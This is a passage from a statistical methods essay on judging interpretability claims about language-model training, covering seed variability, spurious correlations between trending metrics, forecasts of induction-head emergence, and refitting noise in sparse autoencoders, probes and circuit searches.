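| 36 of 36 | 90% to 100% |

Therefore, even when a change appears in three runs out of three, most runs of the recipe may never show it. Truong and colleagues give these bounds for their own results of ten out of ten and 28 out of 30.

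Comparing the shares of runs that learn a task at two model sizes also takes many seeds. If all ten Pythia runs of one size learn the task, the difference from another size is significant under a permutation test only if at least five of the other size's ten runs fail to learn it.

The share of runs that grok can depend on more than the seeds. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), for a sixth of the seeds, whether the network grokked depended on tiny rounding differences from adding numbers in a different order. Rerunning a seed on another machine may therefore give a different outcome, but the two runs don't count as independent seeds because they share their initial weights and data order. The paper recommends reporting success rates over many seeds and describing the hardware and software used.

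A criterion that requires every seed to show the change becomes stricter as seeds are added. Song and Ye define the onset of grokking as the smallest model for which all ten seeds generalize later than they memorize. Using only the first five seeds changed the classification of 76 of their 1,736 combinations of model size and dataset. A single seed without a delay rules out a model size under this criterion, even if other seeds are unfinished. When they used the mean or median delay instead, they couldn't determine the onset for any of their ten main datasets, because the values for smaller models depended on unfinished runs.

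## Claims that two changes coincide or come in order

Many claims about training connect two metrics, for instance that accuracy jumped when a certain attention head formed, or that one head formed before another. Estimating precisely when each change happened isn't enough to support such a claim, since two unrelated metrics can move together in a run simply because both change as training goes on.

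### Why trending metrics correlate

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. One metric jumps from 0 to 1 at step 4,000 and another at step 7,000. Their correlation is 0.64, and the usual test gives p = 0.002, although the jumps are 3,000 steps apart. If two metrics rise at every checkpoint, their rank correlation is exactly 1, whatever the shapes of the curves.

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) reported a correlation of 0.95 between England's death rate and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England, over 46 years in which both fell. By the usual formula, the odds against this happening by chance were many millions to one. More recently, The Transmitter described a satirical study in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price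 of cryptocurrency.

Yule also drew pairs of unrelated artificial series, each with ten values. When the series tended to keep moving in the same direction, as smooth curves do, more than a third of the pairs had a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9.

Economists call the same mistake in a regression a spurious regression. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus new noise. When they regressed one 50-value random walk on an independent one, they found a significant relationship at the 5% level 76% of the time. With five independent random walks as explanatory variables, the rate was 96%.

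Longer series make this worse. Phillips (1986) showed that the $t$ statistic grows with the square root of the number of observations, so the test always finds a relationship if the series are long enough. Switching to rank correlations doesn't help. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, found that the usual tests of Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients gave false positives about 94% of the time with 2,000 observations. At that length, a Spearman correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant, rather than the usual 0.044. They also proved that shuffling or resampling individual observations fails in the same way.

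Even metrics on a plateau can appear related. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, simulated independent first-order autoregressions. With $\rho=0.9$ and 100 observations, the usual test gave false positives 51.5% of the time, and a standard correction for serial dependence reduced this only to 30.6%. Their theory implies that $n$ pairs of values are equivalent to

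$$n\,\frac{1-\rho_A\rho_B}{1+\rho_A\rho_B}$$

independent pairs, where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the autocorrelations of the two metrics. For 143 checkpoints with both at 0.9, that is 15. If either metric has no serial dependence, the fraction is 1 and the usual test works.

### What differencing and detrending leave behind

Granger and Newbold also recommended comparing the changes from one observation to the next, a step called differencing. For pure random walks, this brought the false positive rate close to 5%. When they added independent noise to each value, similar to measurement error at each checkpoint, the rate was still 7% to 13% after differencing. They warned that differencing might not remove the problem completely.

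Differencing can fail completely to remove spurious correlation between smooth learning curves. Suppose two unrelated metrics approach their plateaus as $1-e^{-t/10}$ and $1-e^{-t/20}$, with $t$ counted in checkpoints. Over 143 checkpoints, their correlation is 0.95. The correlation between their changes is also 0.95, because each metric changes in proportion to its remaining distance from its plateau. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line from each curve still leaves a correlation of 0.95, because the remaining curves have similar arched shapes.

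Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tested several remedies on simulated neurons whose activity drifted slowly and was unrelated to an animal's behaviour. Removing the part of each series that a first-order autoregression predicts still left too many false positives, because the drifts included gradual shifts between levels, which such a model can't describe. Training transitions are also shifts of this kind.

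Testing on held-out data didn't solve the problem either. When Harris fitted the relationship on earlier trials and tested it only on later ones, the neurons still appeared to predict an unrelated, slowly changing behaviour in 61% of simulations. Fitting a relationship on early checkpoints and confirming it on later ones has the same weakness.

### Comparing true pairs with mismatched ones

Harris argues that a correlation between two time series should mean a relationship that holds across repetitions of the experiment. This leads to a test called session permutation, which checks whether neural activity matches the behaviour in its own recording session better than the behaviour in other sessions.

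Harris doesn't discuss neural network training, so using the test there is an extrapolation, but runs of one recipe with separate seeds should meet its main requirement, independence. For $k$ runs with metrics $A$ and $B$, it would work like this:

1. Choose a measure $V$ of how well two trajectories match, such as the correlation between them or the closeness of their emergence times.
2. Add up $V$ over the true pairs, in which both metrics come from the same run.
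3. Reassign the $B$ trajectories to the runs in every possible order $\pi$ and calculate
$$T_\pi=\sum_{s=1}^{k}V\big(A_s,B_{\pi(s)}\big).$$
4. The p-value is the share of the $k!$ orders, including the true one, whose total is at least as high as that of the true pairs.

The test works because mismatched pairs share the recipe's general trends. In the model $Y=\mu+b+u+e$, both metrics have mean curves $\mu$ that rise in every run, which raises the scores of true and mismatched pairs alike. True pairs can score higher only if the two metrics deviate from their mean curves together, for instance because both rise later than usual in the same run.

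The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/6 with three runs, 1/24 (0.042) with four, and 1/120 with five, so at least four runs are needed to reach the 5% level. Harris asks for at least five sessions. With many runs, a random sample of orders is enough. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* used 1,000 random orders and cut all sessions to the same length.

Coarse checkpoints can raise the smallest possible p-value by giving different runs the same recorded time. In the fictitious experiment, the four successful runs met the induction criterion at steps 4,000, 5,000, 5,000 and 7,000. Suppose accuracy on repeated text passed its threshold exactly 1,000 steps later in each run. If $V$ uses only these times, swapping the two runs with equal times doesn't change it, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/24, or 0.083.

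If all runs change at the same step, every pairing matches equally well and the test has no power. The two changes might be closely linked, or each might be caused separately by something that happens at that step in every run, such as a change in the learning rate. Running more seeds of the same recipe can't distinguish between these explanations.

A positive result also has more than one possible explanation. Some runs may learn everything faster, which would make unrelated metrics match. To check for this, we can test whether $A$ matches $B$ better than it matches other metrics that change at about the same time. Two metrics calculated partly from the same quantity will match for trivial reasons. All the runs must also share one recipe. If we pooled runs with different learning rates, the true pairs would match simply because both metrics in a pair come from the same recipe.

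With a single run, we can't test a transition this way, but we can test whether two metrics fluctuate together on a plateau. Harris's linear shift test compares the middle part of one series with the simultaneous part of the other, then with parts shifted by up to 19 observations in either direction. On a plateau of 143 checkpoints, the middle part would be 105 checkpoints long. The relationship is significant at the 5% level if the unshifted match is better than all 38 shifted ones. The test requires at least one series to be stationary. In simulations of unrelated series, its false positive rate was under 3%.

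### Measuring leads within each run

To claim that change A comes before change B, we can calculate the lead in each run $s$, $L_s=T_{B,s}-T_{A,s}$, and treat these leads as the observations. When some runs are slow at everything, this is much more precise than comparing average times, because the subtraction cancels the delay that both changes share.

Suppose the times of the two changes each have a standard deviation of 1,000 steps across seeds and a correlation of 0.95. The lead of one change over the other then has a standard deviation of 316 steps. With five runs, the typical 95% $t$ interval for the average lead is about ±390 steps. Treating the two sets of times as unrelated samples would give about ±1,460 steps.

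Checkpoint spacing adds uncertainty to every lead. If $A$ changed between steps 3,000 and 4,000 and $B$ between 4,000 and 5,000, $A$'s lead could be anything from 0 to 2,000 steps. If both changed in the same gap, the run provides no evidence about their order.

A run in which $A$ changes but $B$ never does has a right-censored lead. If neither changes, the run has no lead. As with emergence times, dropping such runs limits the claim to runs in which both changes happen.

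Smoothing can also make a change appear too early. A centred average over five checkpoints starts to rise two checkpoints before the metric jumps, because it includes later values. If we smooth only $A$ and use a low threshold for detecting changes, $A$ can seem to change first even when both metrics jump at the same time.

### How thresholds can reverse the order

The order of two changes may depend on the thresholds used to date them. Suppose metric $A$ rises in a straight line from 0 at step 2,000 to 1 at step 10,000, and metric $B$ does so from 0 at step 4,000 to 1 at step 6,000. $A$ reaches 0.1 before $B$ does, but it reaches 0.5 after $B$.

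| Threshold for both metrics | $A$ crosses at | $B$ crosses at | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3,600 | 4,400 | $A$, by 800 steps |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 5,000 | $B$, by 1,000 steps |
| 0.8 | 8,400 | 5,600 | $B$, by 2,800 steps |

The order reverses at a threshold of one third. Repeating the training with more seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, because with fixed thresholds the order could be the same in every seed. Using the same threshold for both metrics isn't neutral either when one is an attention score and the other an accuracy.

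Reporting the order for a range of thresholds therefore helps. The case for an order is strongest when $A$ has completed 90% of its rise before $B$ has completed 10%, because the order is then the same for any thresholds between those levels. If the curves overlap more than that, it is more accurate to say that $A$ started first or finished first.

### Forecasting induction heads in 30 runs

When one change leads another consistently across seeds, it can be used to forecast the later one. Howe tested this with the 30 small transformers from the previous section. Induction heads depend on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which attends to the preceding token and marks the current position with it. The induction head uses these marks to find its target.

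Howe's alarm went off when the highest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Induction counted as emerged when the model's advantage in predicting repeated text was at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. An advantage of 2 nats means the model gave the correct token about seven times the probability.

The alarm came before emergence in all 30 runs, by 825 to 1,125 steps (median 975). Across runs, the rank correlation between alarm time and emergence time was 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). Each independent run contributes only one pair of times, so this isn't a nonsense correlation between trajectories. The slowest run's alarm came after the fastest run had acquired induction, so the lead was much clearer within runs than in a comparison of all alarm times with all emergence times.

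A high correlation doesn't guarantee an early warning. Howe also tried the training loss as a signal, choosing the best threshold after the fact. The loss had the same correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

The 975-step lead also depends on the chosen criteria, and a higher threshold for the previous-token score would have shortened it. In OLMo-2, a public model family, Howe found a previous-token score of 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, before the model could copy repeated text. The next checkpoint with a reported result was at 21 billion tokens. With a threshold of 0.25, the 1-billion-token checkpoint would no longer have shown that the precursor came first.

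### Conformal intervals

Howe added intervals to the forecasts with a method called split conformal prediction. It uses the errors of earlier forecasts and doesn't assume a normal distribution. In its standard form, it works like this:

1. Set aside $n$ runs for calibration and record how far each forecast was from the true emergence time.
2. Sort these errors by size. For a 90% interval, take the one at rank $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up.
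3. For a new run, extend the interval by that amount on both sides of the forecast.

Howe calibrated on 15 runs, so the rank is 15, which selects the largest error. If the new run is exchangeable with those 15, each of the 16 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The new run then falls outside the interval with probability 1/16, which gives coverage of about 94%. This figure is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. For one set in 20, the true coverage is below 82%.

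The method needs at least 9 calibration runs for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. With five runs, even an interval set by the largest error has coverage of only 5/6, or 83%.

Howe's intervals were about 300 steps wide, while the emergence times ranged over 1,750 steps. The intervals contained the true time in all 15 remaining runs. But the forecast used a lead of 975 steps, which is also the median lead across all 30 runs, so the test runs may have influenced the choice of lead.

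Better evidence comes from runs that Howe trained after settling on the rule. The rule covered ten of ten runs with a wider model and less repetition in the training text, and nine of ten with a different artificial language. The combined result, 19 of 20, gives an exact 95% interval of 75% to 99.9% for coverage.

A conformal guarantee doesn't extend to a new training recipe, because the new runs aren't exchangeable with the old ones. Halving the learning rate made the lead between the alarm and emergence 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe then found that in 80 runs from several recipes, the alarm usually came at about 84% of the time to emergence, and replaced the fixed lead with a proportional one. The new rule predicted emergence at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and emergence fell within that range in all five runs at a new learning rate.

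This rule works for more recipes but is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts emergence between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That range is almost as wide as the spread across seeds that the original forecast was meant to explain.

### When the precursor appears without the event

All the leads so far come from runs in which induction emerged, so they don't show how often the precursor appears without it. To find out, Howe trained 15 models that couldn't acquire induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, which gave them nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, while the mechanism needs two. The alarm never went off. If we treat the 15 runs as draws from one population, this result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 22%.

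Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition, but they weren't useful for predicting that text. Howe then designed another language in which the previous token helped determine the next one, so the heads were useful on their own. This time the alarm went off in all ten runs that couldn't acquire induction. A previous-token head therefore isn't enough to show that induction will follow, even though one formed before induction in every successful run of the original experiment.

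Howe had also specified in advance a stricter alarm, which required a previous-token head and early signs of copying at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and had a median lead of 1,900 steps in ten successful ones. It also gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked runs in the study, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 11%.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) shows why a lead should be reported with a false alarm rate, since an alarm can have a long lead just because it goes off too readily. The paper tests an alarm that looks for irregular changes in a small network's predictions before grokking. The alarm went off early in four of five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in six of twelve runs that didn't. A more sensitive version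 went off early in all five and increased the median lead to 1,774 steps, but it gave false alarms in 11 of the 12.

The 95% interval for the median lead, 142 to 2,426 steps, comes from a bootstrap of only four runs. On another set of seeds, the original rule detected none of the grokking runs, so its threshold may not transfer even between seeds.

Howe's results come from one capability with a known precursor, in small transformers trained on artificial languages. For most capabilities, nobody knows a precursor to measure. A developer who trains a large model once also has no other seeds for calibration and no blocked runs for estimating false alarms.

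### What an intervention adds

Even a consistent lead doesn't show that the earlier change causes the later one, because both may depend on something else. In Howe's first language, removing repetition from the training text prevented both previous-token heads and induction heads, so repetition could have caused each of them separately. To test whether induction depends on the previous-token head, we could prevent or delay that head while leaving the text unchanged. If induction is then also missing or late compared with untreated runs from the same seeds, that is direct evidence that it depends on the head.

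Another of Howe's experiments shows that a correlation can be misleading without such a test. In ordinary grokking runs, the overall size of the weights gave warning of generalization. When interventions held the weights at sizes where ordinary runs never generalized, the networks could still generalize, and the median warning time fell to zero.

Interventions on a finished checkpoint, such as the attention patching that Baherwani and colleagues used, can show that a component matters for a behaviour at that checkpoint, but not that the component was needed when the behaviour first appeared.

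Researchers can test an intervention's effect even in a single run if they choose its time at random. Harris calls the equivalent method for recordings the pseudosession method and considers it the most reliable of those tested. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* used it for the side on which a stimulus appeared.

In a training run, we could pick one of 20 possible steps at random and change the data there. We then measure how much the metric changes after that step and after each of the other 19. If the change is largest at the chosen step, the p-value is 1/20. Serial dependence and trends don't invalidate this test, because its probabilities come from the random choice of step. But the result applies only to that run.

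## Measurement noise from tools refitted at each checkpoint

The prefix-matching score is a fixed formula, so anyone who applies it to the same weights and the same random sequences gets the same value. Many other claims about training depend on tools that researchers first have to fit to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token:

- A probe predicts some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the activations.
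- A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates the activations at each token as a sum of a few of them.
- A crosscoder is a dictionary fitted to several checkpoints at once, so that each feature has a version at every checkpoint.
- A circuit search looks for a small set of the model's components and connections that accounts for a behaviour.

If we refit the tool at each checkpoint, the result can change even where the model hasn't. This refitting noise is part of the measurement error $e_s(t)$. We have to refit the tool to see it, because testing an already fitted tool on new examples doesn't reveal it.

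### Two dictionaries for the same weights

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted two dictionaries of 32,768 features to the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both dictionaries were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one across the dictionaries to maximize total cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical, for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

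The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. If they had come from consecutive checkpoints, a researcher could have reported that 58% of the features disappeared between the checkpoints. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Overlap fell when more features could be active at once and rose when the dictionaries trained for longer.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fitted 96 dictionaries to one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears across dictionaries. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less. Unstable features from different dictionaries also spanned much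 the same subspace, so a feature may be missing from another dictionary only because that dictionary divides the subspace differently.

Tracking only the most important features doesn't necessarily reduce refitting noise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in Pythia-160M, only 9% of the 50 features whose removal hurt the model most reappeared in a second dictionary. A few extremely large activations put 93% of the activation variance in that model along a single direction, which a dictionary can rebuild from many different combinations of features. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before fitting, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared across the affected models. The share of all features that reappeared stayed between 44% and 68%, so removing the direction fixes the ranking but not refitting noise in general.

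### The same-checkpoint control

The basic control is to refit the tool several times on the same checkpoint and measure how much its results vary. Only change between checkpoints beyond that amount can count as change in the model.

Suppose the team from the fictitious experiment fits a dictionary of 1,000 features at step 2,000 of run 1 and another at step 10,000. Only 480 features match, so it looks as if 520 died and 520 were born. The control works like this:

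1. Fit three dictionaries at each checkpoint, each from a different seed.
2. Match the dictionaries from the same checkpoint with each other. Suppose 600 features match on average, at both checkpoints.
3. Match every dictionary from step 2,000 with every one from step 10,000. Suppose the average is 480.

Refitting alone leaves 400 features unmatched, so it can account for all but 120 of the 520 apparent disappearances. More than 120 features really disappeared, though, because refitting would have left some of them unmatched anyway. If a share $q$ of the features persisted, and persisting features match 60% of the time while lost ones never do, then $0.6\,q=0.48$ and $q=0.8$. So 200 features disappeared, including 80 that refitting would have left unmatched. If the features that are easy to recover are also the ones that persist, the true loss is larger still.

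We can test the difference with the permutation test for two groups of runs, using dictionaries in place of runs. As before, three dictionaries per group are too few to reach the 5% level, but four are enough. A significant result applies only to this run, because refitting a dictionary doesn't capture the variation between training seeds.

The comparison across checkpoints and the control must also treat the dictionaries' seeds the same way. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that this explains why other researchers matched features so well between neighbouring layers. If a team uses one seed across checkpoints but different seeds for the control, the control will overstate the noise in the checkpoint comparison and may hide real change.

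For claims about a single feature, we need that feature's own reappearance rate. If nothing has changed, a feature that reappears in 95% of refits will be missing from all three of three independent dictionaries about once in 8,000 times. A feature that reappears in half of refits will be missing from all three one time in eight. Estimating these rates takes many refits.

### Births and deaths of features in Pythia

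Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied when features emerge and disappear in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They fitted a separate dictionary to each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They then matched features between consecutive checkpoints by how strongly their activity correlated over 20,000 tokens, and accepted a match if the correlation was at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched feature at the later checkpoint as a birth and an unmatched feature at the earlier checkpoint as a death.

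The published counts, in thousands, are of feature–token pairs. A newborn feature that is active on 5,000 of the tokens therefore adds 5,000 births.

| Steps | Pairs of consecutive checkpoints | Births, 160M | Deaths, 160M | Births, 410M | Deaths, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1 | 1,288 | 225 | 1,414 | 306 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 154 | 77 | 287 | 115 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 4 | 91 | 366 | 82 | 136 |

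Stecher and colleagues conclude that features change about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Rates per step exaggerate this contrast because each checkpoint adds one refit and later checkpoints are further apart. If each refit produced the same number of false births, the rate of false births per step would be 9 times lower in the second period than in the first, and 33 times lower in the third.

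The counts per pair of checkpoints are more convincing. In the smaller model they fall from 1,288 to 154 and then to about 23, a 57-fold drop that constant refitting noise can't cause. The remaining explanation is that dictionaries fitted near the start of training are much less reproducible. A few refits at steps 0 and 1,000 could test this.

Their survival results are harder to interpret. Of the features present at step 1,000 in the smaller model, 43% of the quarter with the broadest activity lasted to the end, but only 0.6% of the narrowest quarter did. A feature must be matched five times in a row to count as surviving. Even if the model hadn't changed, we would see about these survival rates if each match succeeded independently 84% of the time for broad features and 36% for narrow ones. Such a difference in match rates is plausible because rarely active features are also harder to recover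 from a single set of weights.

Their main claim is about 51 "carriers" in the smaller model, features that they could follow through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of these, 37 (73%) were already present at step 1,000. When they required all six checkpoints, the share rose to 100%, which they take as support for early formation. But step 1,000 is one of the six, so every feature that meets the stricter requirement must be present there. Both figures count the same 37 features, and the share rose only because the total fell from 51 to 37.

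Removing the carriers raised the model's loss by 0.90, while removing a similar number of less persistent features raised it by 0.57. In Pythia-410M the figures were 0.52 and 0.14. Gerasimov and colleagues found that reproducible features matter more even within a single finished model, so a gap like this doesn't have to come from the features' history.

As controls, Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other initializations and with dictionaries trained on more data. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%, but similar counts don't show that the same features were found again, since two sets of about 50 could have none in common. The paper gives no match rate for two dictionaries fitted to the same checkpoint, so its controls don't separate change in the model from the effect of refitting. The noise could be considerable, because each dictionary trained on at most 256,000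 activations, while Paulo and Belrose used billions. The noise may also vary during training. The largest activation in layer 8 of the smaller model rose from 301 at step 10,000 to 655 at step 40,000 and fell to 283 by the end, and Delisle and Tan's results suggest that such extremes affect which features a dictionary finds.

One event in the study is clearly a change in the model. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, which accounts for many of the late feature deaths. The largest raw activation in that layer, which doesn't depend on any dictionary, fell from 108 to 15 over the same period. At the final checkpoint, training the dictionary on ten times as much data changed the number of active features only from 37 to 38.

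### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time. If $x_c$ are the activations at checkpoint $c$ for some token, the crosscoder computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W_{\text{dec}}^{c}f+b_{\text{dec}}^{c}.$$

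Each token has one list of feature strengths $f$ shared by all checkpoints, with negative values set to zero by a ReLU. Each checkpoint has its own decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{c}$, which turns these strengths back into activations. A feature is effectively absent at a checkpoint where its decoder direction has a length near zero. Because the features are fitted jointly across checkpoints, a feature can't seem to disappear just because a second fit missed it.

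The drawback is that the crosscoder determines what counts as the same feature. It can treat an early direction and a late one as one feature because they are useful on the same tokens, even if the model uses them differently. It may also need two features for a concept that applies to a few words early in training and to many later, which will make it look as if one feature replaced the other.

A crosscoder is still a single fit. Bayazit and colleagues trained theirs from three seeds, and all three reconstructed the activations well. They may not have found the same features, because dictionaries with little overlap can reconstruct equally well. In Pythia-1B, the importance for grammar tasks of one feature, which detects the word piece *man*, was split across three checkpoints: 52% at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. The model may have stopped using the feature and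 returned to it, or another feature may have taken over its role at the middle checkpoint. Seeing the same pattern in a second crosscoder would make the first explanation more credible.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested this kind of stability directly. They studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for each possible next token, and fitted one dictionary to it across 32 checkpoints. They sorted features by whether their decoder length peaked early and decayed, persisted, or emerged late. For Pythia-160M, with 8,192 features, the share that decayed early was:

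| Weight on sparsity | Number of fits | Share of features that decay early |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 45.6% to 46.1% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 27.8% |
| 1.35 | 3 | 17.8% to 18.1% |
| 1.8 | 1 | 6.8% |

The last three rows also used an extra loss term for inactive features. Refitting with a new seed hardly changes the share, but changing the settings changes it much more. An error bar based only on new seeds would be under one point wide and would miss nearly all of this uncertainty.

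The choice of checkpoints mattered even more. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of features decayed early, but the share fell to 0.02% when He et al. refitted the dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256. When they kept those checkpoints in the fit and excluded them only from the classification, the share was 25.4%, so the drop came from a change in the dictionary itself.

Their estimate of when the readout changes most was much more stable. The largest change fell between step 512 and about step 1,600 for 20 of the 21 dictionaries for three Pythia sizes, and in the next window for the other. This timing therefore depends little on the tool. It could still depend on the training run, since the 21 dictionaries cover only three runs, all with the same data order.

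### Probes

A standard probe such as penalized logistic regression has one best solution for a given training set, so the seed used to fit it hardly matters. The noise comes mostly from the choice of training examples, and we can measure it by drawing new examples and refitting the probe. The probe scores that van der Wal and colleagues compared across Pythia seeds also contain this noise.

A good score also doesn't show that the model has learned anything. He et al. trained probes to tell whether the first or second name in a sentence was the recipient of a gift. At step 0 of Pythia-6.9B, before any training, the probe was already 92.8% accurate, because even random weights pass on a lot of information about the prompt. Only a rise above this starting value can be due to training.

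Fitting one probe and using it at every checkpoint also avoids refitting noise, but this measures whether the model still uses the same direction. Changing the readout can change the measured accuracy even when the activations are the same. On a subject–verb agreement task, He and colleagues decoded the activations of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 with three readouts. Accuracy was 80.0% with the readout from the same step, 92.5% with the final readout, and 56.6% with the final readout rotated to align with the early one.

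### How stable circuit searches are

Many circuit searches score each connection, or edge, by how much the model's output changes when that edge carries the activation from an altered prompt. They average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the resulting circuit varies when the model stays fixed.

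In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% and 10% of the mean, respectively. Errors of that size matter little for a very important edge, but they can move an edge near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

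Méloux and colleagues compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The table gives averages over three models and up to three tasks. The last column illustrates each average with two circuits of 20 edges each.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Edges in common, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 14 |
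| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 18 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 18 |

The first two rows should be closer, because resampling varies a plain average about as much as drawing new datasets of the same size does. They may differ because the bootstrap exaggerates the instability when a cutoff decides which edges stay, or because the datasets differed in size.

Changing the method had a larger effect. On a task about predicting later years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.086, so they shared only three edges. The two circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour about equally well, failing to match it on 20% and 19% of prompts. The index was even lower, 0.071, on a task about names, but the circuits there failed to match the model on roughly 70% or more of prompts, so they were poor descriptions of it.

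Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. To show that a circuit changed during training, we need to compare the index between checkpoints with the index between resamples at the same checkpoint. If the index between the circuits from steps 2,000 and 10,000 is 0.56, and resampling the prompts at either checkpoint also gives 0.56, there is no evidence of change. Tracking the average scores of individual edges is usually more informative than tracking which edges are in the circuit, because the scores don't depend on a cutoff.

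### The same prompts at every checkpoint

Researchers normally evaluate all checkpoints on the same prompts. A prompt that is hard for the model at one checkpoint tends to be hard at the next, so the errors at the two checkpoints are correlated. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the score across prompts and $r$ the correlation between the two scores on the same prompt. With $n$ independently drawn prompts, the variance of the difference in average score is

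$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A_2-\bar A_1)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}.$$

If both standard deviations equal $\sigma$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)/n$. With separate prompts for each checkpoint, the correlation would be zero and the variance would be $2\sigma^2/n$. A correlation of 0.8 therefore makes the standard error of the difference less than half what it would be with separate prompts.

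When answers are scored right or wrong, only the questions whose result changes affect the difference in accuracy. If a share $g$ of $n$ questions goes from wrong to right and a share $l$ from right to wrong, the difference is $g-l$ and its variance is $[g+l-(g-l)^2]/n$. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 60% to 63% because the model gains 60 questions and loses 30. The 95% interval for the rise is 3 ± 1.9 points. The formula for two separate sets of questions would give 3 ± 4.3 points, which includes zero.

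*Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence keeps up with changes in its knowledge. On the full set of quiz questions, a simple confidence measure separated right from wrong answers about as well as one trained on the same checkpoints, with scores of 0.886 and 0.890, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also uses the questions that changed, 90 in this example, as a separate test set. On those, the simple measure scored 0.760 and the trained one 0.825. The gap was smaller on the full set because most questions were easy or hard at every checkpoint.

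Pairing doesn't remove the error that all checkpoints share. If the chosen prompts happen to be easy, the whole curve is too high. This error cancels in differences between checkpoints, but it still affects the level and the step at which the curve crosses a threshold. If a score rises by 0.1 per 1,000 steps and the prompts make it 0.03 too high throughout, it will cross any threshold 300 steps too early. Every seed evaluated on those prompts will have a similar error, so the crossing steps can be wrong even when they agree closely across seeds.

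The shared error also limits what we gain by averaging over checkpoints. If any two of $T$ checkpoints have correlation $r$, the variance of the average due to the choice of prompts is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{T}\Big).$$

With 20 checkpoints and $r=0.8$, this variance is $0.81\,\sigma^2/n$. Treating the errors as independent would give $0.05\,\sigma^2/n$, making the standard error a quarter of the correct size. This is another reason to use the same resampled prompts at every checkpoint, as in the Multi-Bootstrap. Drawing new prompts for each checkpoint would make the error bars too wide for differences between checkpoints and too narrow for averages over the curve.

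## What interpretability papers report

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. For a claim about training, we can ask how many runs and checkpoints support it, what was resampled to compute its error bars, whether those error bars apply to the run or to the training recipe, and whether the claim is worded no more broadly than that. The eight studies below aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common any practice is. The first two shaped current practice, and the other six are from 2026.

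- Olsson and colleagues described the abrupt formation of induction heads.
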